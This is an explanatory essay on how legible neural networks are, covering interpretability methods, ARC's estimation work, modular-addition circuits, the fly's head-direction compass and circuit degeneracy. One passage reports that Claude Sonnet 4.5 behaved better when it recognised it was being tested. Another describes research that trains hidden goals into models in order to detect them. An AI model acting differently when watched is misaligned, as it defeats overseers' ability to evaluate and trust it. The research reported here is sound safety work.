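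Such analogies may be a reasonable guide before anyone has looked inside a network, but they are weak evidence once researchers can inspect every part. Researchers can also remove a single neuron and rerun the network, an experiment that meteorologists cannot do on past weather.

### The record of failed methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from interpretability research. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a decision, barely changed in one test when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used another dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found components involved in one task, but these explained the model's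 behaviour less well when the question format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The first two cases should lower confidence in claimed successes, but they are not evidence that networks lack order. The Chinchilla result is more relevant because the researchers found something real, but it covered only part of the task. Hendrycks and Hiscott offer two possible explanations for the trouble with sparse autoencoders. Some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or the model may not use a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all. Only the second explanation would mean there is nothing legible to find.

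### What to expect as models grow

Lillicrap and Kording expect a system that does many things at a human level to be less compressible than one that only plays Go or recognises objects. If they are right, a short list of rules should explain a smaller share of what models do as they become larger and more general, and each further page of explanation should add less. Some parts could stay fully readable. For example, an induction head might do the same job in a huge model as in a small one, but account for less of the model's behaviour.

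*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) offers limited support for this view. It measured how consistently OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, used the same components for different examples of a task during training. Reuse was 44–67% early in training, depending on the task, but later fell to 19–26% on the task with the names and 7–19% on addition. This suggests that the model came to handle different examples in different ways. But its accuracy on addition stayed near chance for most of training, so there may have been no addition algorithm to find. A final phase of training on selected data raised reuse on one task and lowered it on another.

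The amount of training data may matter as much as the size of the model. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise examples until they run out of room, then begin to learn general patterns. One model they mention has 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store less than 4 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000 of that text, so it cannot memorise it all. A larger model trained on the same text would have more room to memorise examples. If developers increase the data along with the model, the pressure to find general patterns remains, though the model could still learn thousands of narrow patterns rather than a single procedure.

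## The view that networks are legible only in part

Some researchers expect to find readable structure in a large network but do not expect to read all of it. They disagree about whether the rest is a mass of narrow rules, an orderly mechanism too large for a person to follow, or something that looks disorderly only because researchers are describing it at the wrong level.

### Main factors and a messy tail

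In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind what they do, but that good performance also depends on "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and sees little progress in understanding these heuristics.

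One project that the team supervised illustrates the legible part. Two researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could backtrack fairly well if someone else started the sentence, but it was bad at choosing when to do so. The researchers therefore let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to choose when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that "it learned when to backtrack" explains much, but not all, of what the extra training added.

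The team was disappointed largely by sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. It had hoped that they would turn any activation into readable features, but a significant reconstruction error remained. Larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to reconstruct, so the error was more than noise. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on a few of these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Ablation results were unclear because other components compensated for the one removed. Models had also begun to use tools and act over many steps, which leaves much more to explain than a single prediction.

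Partial knowledge has still proved useful. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with very little understanding of how the model recognised a test. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, and so cause some of the misbehaviour, but doubts that this happened.

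The team now judges its research by "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for problems it expects with future AI. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, describes the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other safety techniques for the rest.

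Most of these reasons concern methods, so they don't settle whether networks contain clean algorithms. The messy tail is how the team interprets its own record, and the team says its change of course does not depend on that interpretation.

### Explanations too large to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wants explanations that account for a network fully. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it to work out how the network behaves. ARC calls such a calculation mechanistic if it deduces the behaviour from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

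Consider a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and replaces negative results with zero. What is its average output? One way to find out is to run it on random inputs, but it takes about 85,000 of them to bring the typical error down to 0.01. The other way is to look at the weights. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is

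5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

This calculation does not run the neuron at all.

A second layer makes the problem harder. Suppose another neuron computes 4x₁ − 3x₂ and also replaces negative results with zero. Its average output is again 1.99, and it varies independently of the first. A third neuron subtracts the second output from the first and replaces negative results with zero. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.13. If it followed a bell curve, the third neuron's average output would be 4.13 / √(2π), or about 1.65, but the correct answer is 1.41. The bell curve is a poor fit because the first two neurons both output zero at the same time in a quarter of cases, which makes the difference exactly zero.

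ARC's method reduces such errors by keeping track of more numbers, the cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer. When a layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights W, the list of averages m and the table of covariances C change as follows:

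m → Wm  and  C → WCWᵀ

The step that removes negative values requires an approximation, which improves as the algorithm tracks more orders. Wide layers also make the approximation more accurate, because a sum of hundreds of signals is usually much closer to a bell curve than the difference between two signals is.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, their method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that particular high-order departures can matter much more in a trained network, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. That advice would be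 the explanation, and ARC is far from being able to supply it for large models. ARC's researchers more or less fully understand a trained network with 32 parameters but not one with 432, according to its *AlgZoo* (2026).

ARC is interested in average outputs because they include the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of an alarm by sampling the detector's output would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. This structure is easy for a person to understand, but ARC expects most structure in real networks to be far more complicated.

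If people can't read an explanation, they need another way to judge it. ARC's main test is whether estimates based on the explanation are at least as accurate as estimates from sampling that use the same amount of computation. ARC also requires the explanation to help with randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't just state the answer. A stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on and those that it leaves unexplained, both measured in bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood only if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied. A case-by-case list of everything a network does would usually fail this test, because the list contains too many coincidences.

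ARC therefore treats whether a network contains a mechanism as a separate question from whether people can read it. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". There is also disagreement about whether anyone can find the explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that one necessary step seems extremely hard and that nobody knows how to do it. A reply to that post counters that ARC's plan has since become more concrete and no longer seems to need the step.

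### Cells or populations

Neuroscientists disagree about the level at which to explain the brain. *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (Barack and Krakauer, 2021) distinguishes a "Sherringtonian" view from a "Hopfieldian" one. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by the connections between particular nerve cells, and on the Sherringtonian view, thought will have the same kind of explanation. John Hopfield showed how a network can compute through the joint activity of many units. On the Hopfieldian view, the activity of a whole population of neurons explains thought, and the wiring matters only because it helps produce that activity.

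In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a field of dots, some drifting in the same direction and the rest moving at random, and reports the direction by moving its eyes. The cell-level explanation is that cells in one brain area respond to motion, cells in a second area add up this evidence over time, and the eyes move when the total reaches a threshold. But many cells in the second area do not individually show a steady build-up, which appears when researchers combine the activity of many cells.

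A simple model shows how this can happen. Let z be a running total of the evidence, e the latest evidence, and u some unrelated quantity, such as how alert the monkey is. Suppose the population follows the rule

z_new = z_old + e

and that each cell's activity is az + bu, where a and b differ from cell to cell. No cell with both terms tracks the total alone, but any two cells with different mixtures are enough to recover it. For example, if one cell's activity is z + u and another's is z − u, their average is z. Another monkey could have different mixtures in every cell and still follow the same rule. A researcher who described the cells one by one would produce a long and confusing list, although the population's procedure fits on one line.

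Barack and Krakauer favour the population view for thought but accept that the cell-level view may work for simple reflexes. They compare the two levels to two steps in explaining a broken window. The glass broke because it was brittle, and it was brittle because of its molecular structure. Some single cells seem to have clear functions, which is a difficulty for their view. Grid cells, for instance, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Barack and Krakauer reply that such cells may result from how the population represents space, in which case their neat responses are not the basic explanation. In 2023, both took part in a conference session that Lin, Ghosh and colleagues organised to reconcile the two views.

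If artificial networks are similar, a researcher could fail to find an algorithm in individual neurons and then find it in directions across many of them. However, Barack and Krakauer warn that a cell's activity can correlate with a variable without the brain using that cell to compute it. The same is true of a pattern across many cells, so researchers still have to change the pattern and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

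### Giving up too early, or predicting too little

Those who expect legible algorithms to be the norm object that defenders of the middle position mistake the limits of current tools for limits of understanding. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, points to recent progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes the sentence about Ann and Tom with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not attempt to explain the MLPs. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the team had trained new models to be easier to interpret. Even in those models, randomly chosen parts were much less readable than the circuits. Gao also concedes that full understanding may be impossible. But three years of progress is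 a good reason not to treat the failures of one method, such as sparse autoencoders, as final.

Google DeepMind does not rule out that complete reverse engineering could work with more time, and considers it one bet among several. Much of this dispute is about how researchers should spend the next few years, so it could continue even if both sides agreed about what networks contain.

Sceptics can object that "partly legible" is compatible with almost any finding. If researchers find a clean circuit, it belongs to the legible part, and if they find nothing, they were looking at the illegible part. The view is testable only if its defenders state in advance which behaviours will have short explanations and how much those explanations will cover. An intervention can work when nobody understands why, so practical success does not settle how legible a network is. *The pragmatic interpretability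 trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that performs best survives, whether or not it produced understanding.

Partial understanding also gives weak guarantees. One reader of Gao's essay pointed out that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that would invalidate the answer, and concluded that humans cannot reach full understanding. The same argument means that someone who understands 90% of a model cannot be sure that the other 10% is harmless.

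ARC's version is harder to criticize as vague, because its estimates are numbers that can turn out to be wrong. The other versions need similar predictions. The table gives these in simplified form, along with the predictions of the two rival views. ARC would add that even the messy tail has an explanation, in a form that only a machine could use.

| Question | Legible algorithms are the norm | Legible algorithms are the exception | Networks are legible in part |
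|---|---|---|---|
| Do results from small tasks generalise? | Usually | Rarely, since small tasks are unusually easy to describe | Sometimes, so each result needs testing in large models |
| Does one task yield one mechanism? | Usually, in similar networks | Often not | The main steps recur, but details differ |
| Do single units have readable jobs? | Most do, once overlapping features are separated | Few do | Some do; other jobs are readable only across a population |
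| Would present methods find an algorithm that is there? | Often, and better tools will find more | Perhaps, but there is usually none to find | They find prominent parts and miss much of the rest |
| What do language models do on ordinary tasks? | Combine reusable general procedures | Rely on stored facts and many narrow rules | Use a few general steps plus many narrow rules |
| What happens as models grow? | Their parts become at least as legible | A short account explains less and less | The main structure stays readable, but the tail grows |

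## Two clean algorithms nobody designed: modular addition and the fly's compass

Two of the clearest examples of a legible algorithm come from a small transformer trained on modular addition and from the fruit fly's brain. Gradient descent produced the first and evolution the second. Both represent quantities as angles and add them by rotation.

### Generalising late

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. On a clock, five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Every number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56. The network has four attention heads,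 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised a list. Its accuracy on the unseen sums changed little for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

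### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network places the numbers around a circle. It is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7. To add 5 and 4, you number seven evenly spaced points on a circle from 0 to 6. You start at 0, move five points round, then four more. You pass 0 once and stop at 2, the answer.

The network does the same with coordinates. Let w = 2π/7, the angle between neighbouring points. The number a then has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Two identities from school trigonometry turn these into the coordinates of the sum:

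cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of point 2. To turn them into an answer, the network scores every candidate c with a third identity:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the right answer.

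| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

In the real network, the vectors for the input tokens supply the sines and cosines, the attention heads and MLP produce the products, and the last grids of weights compute the scores. Attention heads are well suited to multiplying because each head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the weight and the information are both waves of the same frequency, so their product contains the terms used in the identities. The other two heads make the waves stronger.

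### Why one frequency is not enough

With seven points on the circle, the right answer beats its nearest rivals by 0.38. With 113 points, neighbours are only about 3.2 degrees apart, and the gap shrinks to

1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

A very small error could then give the wrong answer the highest score. Spacing the numbers differently does not fix this by itself. At frequency k, the angle w becomes 2πk/113, which puts consecutive numbers k places apart on the circle. At frequency 14, an answer off by 1 lands 14 places away and scores much lower. But an answer off by 8 lands 8 × 14 = 112 places away, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has some wrong answer that comes this close.

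The remedy is to add up several frequencies, because their near misses fall on different numbers. At frequency 35, an answer that is off by 8 lands almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. Summed over frequencies 14 and 35, it scores about 0.01, while the right answer scores 2. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52):

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59. The gap has grown from 0.0015 to about 2.4. The trained network gives the five somewhat different weights, but it separates the right answer from the others in the same way.

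### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested the formula's intermediate steps as well as its answers. They found the predicted sines and cosines of a + b in ten directions of the MLP's activations, and the formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple single-frequency formula explained over 85% of the variance. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's loss on the test sums rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change.

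In ablation tests, removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output increased the error a lot, but removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The parts that the explanation leaves out were therefore slightly harming the network's performance. When the researchers erased the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm but mostly different frequencies, with three or four in each network.

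Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could trace how it had developed. At each stage of training, they deleted the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes the deletion did little harm, so the network must have relied on memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it did more and more harm, although accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general algorithm was already forming, but noise from the memorised answers drowned it out. By 14,000 passes, weight decay had largely removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums had jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never made this jump, which supports the argument that training favours rules over lists when large weights are penalised.

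He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why different networks settle on different frequencies. They studied a simpler network with 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a weak, random mixture of all the frequencies. They proved that the frequency starting with the largest amplitude and the closest alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest until it is the only one left. A single neuron still gives a noisy score, but neurons that share a frequency have their peaks spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel out, as individual mistakes do in a majority vote.

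### From explanation to proof

Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same result with much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A good explanation yields a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

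Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task even simpler than modular addition. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates. One proof of the networks' accuracy uses the fact that they compute a weighted average. If a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied lists built from them, so nobody has to check those. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation of how the network works.

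| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. It ignores small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. In one step, this assumption gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such irregularities don't accumulate. If so, even a network with a clean algorithm may have no short proof of its accuracy.

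Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to modular addition and pointed out a hole in the original account. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues worked this out for a variant of the network that adds modulo 59 with fixed attention and a slightly different algorithm. For each frequency, with k now standing for the corresponding angle, the MLP approximates this integral:

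∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area. The measured error is 3–5%, but the researchers could prove only that it is no more than 48–70%, depending on the frequency. This is still better than the trivial bound of 100%.

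Proofs for related tasks have had mixed success. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Neither of two earlier, conflicting explanations of the same kind of network gave them a useful guarantee. Even the best current proofs guarantee nothing about larger models as a whole. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

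### The fly's compass

A fruit fly walking in the dark can keep track of its heading by adding each turn to the previous heading, modulo 360 degrees. Decades ago, theorists proposed a circuit for this task to explain cells in mammals that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. The circuit is a ring of nerve cells, one for each heading. Each cell excites the cells with similar headings, and the ring as a whole inhibits the rest. This leaves a single cluster of active cells, called the bump, which sustains itself without input and so stores the heading.

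Two more populations of cells move the bump. Both copy it, but one sends its copy back slightly clockwise of the original and the other slightly counterclockwise. The two copies pull equally while the animal is still, so the bump stays put. When the animal turns, one population becomes more active and the bump shifts in that population's direction.

A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose the cell for heading θ has activity cos(θ − ψ), where ψ is the position of the bump. Let the copies be displaced by an angle δ in each direction, and let v be the turning speed on a scale from −1 to 1. The two copies add up to

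½(1 + v)cos(θ − ψ − δ) + ½(1 − v)cos(θ − ψ + δ) = cos δ cos(θ − ψ) + v sin δ sin(θ − ψ)

This is again a cosine wave, with its peak at ψ + arctan(v tan δ). If v is 0, the peak stays where it was. If δ is 22.5 degrees, a speed of 0.5 moves the peak by 11.7 degrees and a speed of 1 moves it by 22.5, so the bump moves almost in proportion to the turning speed. The result follows from the same trigonometric identities that the transformer uses.

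In 2015, the neuroscientists Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported such a bump in flies that walked in place while a microscope recorded their brain activity. The compass cells' branches form an actual ring, in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain that *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* divides into 16 wedges. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in darkness. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* then traced the movement to a second population of cells that signals turning speed. Maps of the wiring show two groups of these "shift" cells, which receive input from the compass cells and connect back to them, as the theory had predicted.

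In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers also intervened on the circuit by briefly stimulating shift cells while a fly walked in a steady direction. The bump jumped to a new position, and the fly typically turned soon afterwards to compensate. In 40% of trials, this turn brought the bump back to where it had started. The bump therefore influences how the fly steers as well as tracking its heading.

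In 2017, Kim and colleagues reported that the bump tends to slide to its new position when a visual landmark moves a little, but is more likely to jump when the landmark moves far. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* simulated four circuits based on the fly's wiring. All four reproduced the sliding, but most settings produced no jumps.

The ring also has surprisingly few cells. In theory, a small ring should have a few preferred headings towards which the bump drifts. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, found no sign of this drift in several flies walking in the dark. They then proved that a ring of N cells can hold any heading if the strength of the local excitation takes one of N − 3 exact values. For six cells, these are 12, 4 and 2.4 in the units of their model. At slightly different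 values, the bump drifts again. A simple description of the algorithm therefore leaves out the precise tuning that a small ring needs to carry it out.

### How researchers chose these cases

Both cases show that a process with no designer can produce a legible algorithm. The modular addition network learned one even though it had already memorised every sum in its training data and had ample capacity to store them.

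But researchers did not choose these cases at random, which limits what the cases imply about other networks. Both tasks have an unusual symmetry. If you rotate all the points on the circle by one place, the rules of modular addition stay the same, and a compass works the same way whichever direction counts as north. So one rule covers every case, and sines and cosines are the natural way to write it. Facts such as the capital of France and the material of a balloon have no such symmetry connecting them. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls the modular addition method elegant but specific to that task.

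Researchers chose the tasks partly for this tidiness. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are more tractable because complete mathematical descriptions of them exist. Researchers studying the fly knew from theory what to look for and had a ring-shaped structure in which to look. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommends more work on mathematically grounded tasks such as puzzles and games, because they narrow down the algorithms that a brain or network might use. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for making discoveries, but it gives a poor estimate of how common legible algorithms are. Even sceptics would expect a clean algorithm in a network trained on modular addition, so finding one is only weak evidence against their view.

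The details vary even within these tasks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting points, and in 100 of them, every neuron they counted had matching input and output frequencies. Pabst, Gkanias and colleagues (2024) propose a compass circuit for the locust that differs from the fly's in *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit*.

### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

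AlgZoo is a collection of small trained networks that ARC released in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task at least as easy to state as modular addition. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a set of neurons after each number.

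The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and 10 parameters, and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and checks each. It also led to a handmade version that makes no errors. After reading x₀ and then x₁, the two neurons of the handmade version hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

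The network subtracts each number from the other and checks which result is positive. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, which means the second number is smaller.

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. ARC is less confident in this explanation than in the first.

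The approach breaks down for a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters that takes lists of ten numbers. ARC found readable jobs for five of the neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others track what the maximum would be if one particular number were missing, which helps reveal the second-largest value. In the list 4, 9, 7, for example, the maximum drops to 7 only when the 9 is missing. ARC used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those it had designed. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

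ARC's standard is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues used, and nobody has shown that the modular addition network meets it. Even by the looser standard, that network is better understood, since researchers found simple formulas for 433 of its 512 neurons but for only five of the 16 in the network trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The second network has about one five-hundredth as many parameters, and its task can be stated in one sentence, so small size and a simple task are not enough to make a network legible. Symmetry may matter more. Shuffling a list does not change which number is second largest, but a network that reads the list in order cannot easily treat all positions alike. The second network is also wrong on nearly 5% of lists, so no correct procedure for finding the second-largest number could describe it completely.

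## One task, many mechanisms

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm for modular addition in five networks trained from different random starting points. But a small change to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different method. Animals can also produce the same behaviour with very different nerve cells and connections, which biologists call degeneracy.

Degeneracy is easy to confuse with redundancy, which means having spare copies of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper about the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundancy, and a boat with sails and oars has degeneracy. Either boat keeps moving if one means of propulsion fails, but sails need wind and oars need rowers. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew this distinction in 2001 and argued that degeneracy occurs throughout biology.

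A single network can contain several mechanisms for the same job, which is why ablating one of them sometimes does little damage. Different networks can also do the same job with different mechanisms, which raises a separate problem for legibility because an explanation of one network may be false of another.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In crabs and lobsters, a small circuit of nerve cells drives the muscles of the pylorus, a part of the stomach. A pacemaker group of cells fires a burst and inhibits two other kinds of cell, LP and PY. As the inhibition wears off, these cells rebound and fire their own bursts, LP first and PY second. Then the cycle starts again.

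Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. They simulated a simplified version with one pacemaker cell, one LP cell, one PY cell and seven connections (synapses). They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the other three could take six, starting from zero, which removes the connection. They then ran every combination:

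(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits, or 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 measurements of these circuits' rhythms, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, all 15 fell within the range seen in the animals. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of their seven synapses could take any of the tested strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals.

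Still, almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. Circuits with identical synapses but different cells sometimes produced completely different rhythms, so the cells and synapses have to suit one another. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study using a modified version of the model, found that changes in the synapses disrupt the rhythm less than changes in the cells' own electrical properties.

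In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built, but measurements in animals support the main conclusion. Goaillard et al. (2009) recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs. A cycle took from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each kind of cell started and stopped firing at about the same point in the cycle in every crab. The strength of two synapses, the size of one current and the activity of six genes for ion channels all varied considerably between crabs. Some of this variation affected the rhythm. For example, LP cells that received stronger inhibition from one type of pacemaker cell tended to fire later in the cycle.

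The hidden differences between circuits become visible under stress. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that any one property of the circuit typically varies two- to sixfold between animals. Yet as the temperature rises from 7°C to 23°C, the rhythm speeds up and keeps its pattern in virtually all crabs. At higher temperatures, it breaks down in a different way in each animal. In simulations, few randomly chosen circuits can cope with a wide range of temperatures. Each additional demand on a circuit therefore rules out some combinations of properties that would otherwise work.

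Nearly all of these circuits fit the short description above, in which a pacemaker inhibits cells that then rebound in order. They differ mainly in their parameter values, so in Marr's terms the degeneracy is mostly in the implementation. Artificial networks that perform the same task can also differ in their algorithms.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some networks used the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others used a previously undescribed method, the Pizza.

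The Clock and Pizza methods both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to add their angles, which gives another point on the circle. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two inputs, which lies inside the circle, and uses its direction from the circle's center to work out the answer.

In the earlier example of 5 + 4 on the circle of seven points, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43), so their midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). The midpoint lies in the direction of 4.5, halfway between the two numbers. Doubling 4.5 gives 9, which is one full turn of 7 plus 2, so the answer is 2.

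The network therefore needs a way to double an angle, and it can do this approximately with absolute values. If a point (x, y) lies at distance r from the centre and at angle t, then

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos 2t

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 ≈ r sin 2t

For the midpoint in the example, these formulas give −0.14 and 0.79. The network then scores each candidate as the Clock does, by multiplying these values by the candidate's coordinates and adding the results. The right answer, 2, scores 0.81. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.53 and 0.47, and the other candidates score below zero. (The circuits that Zhong and colleagues found in trained networks use a more complicated approximation, but on the same principle.)

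The name comes from the shape of the regions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the points closest to each line form a pair of opposite pizza slices.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall exactly at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint no longer indicates the answer. The scores show the same problem:

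Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

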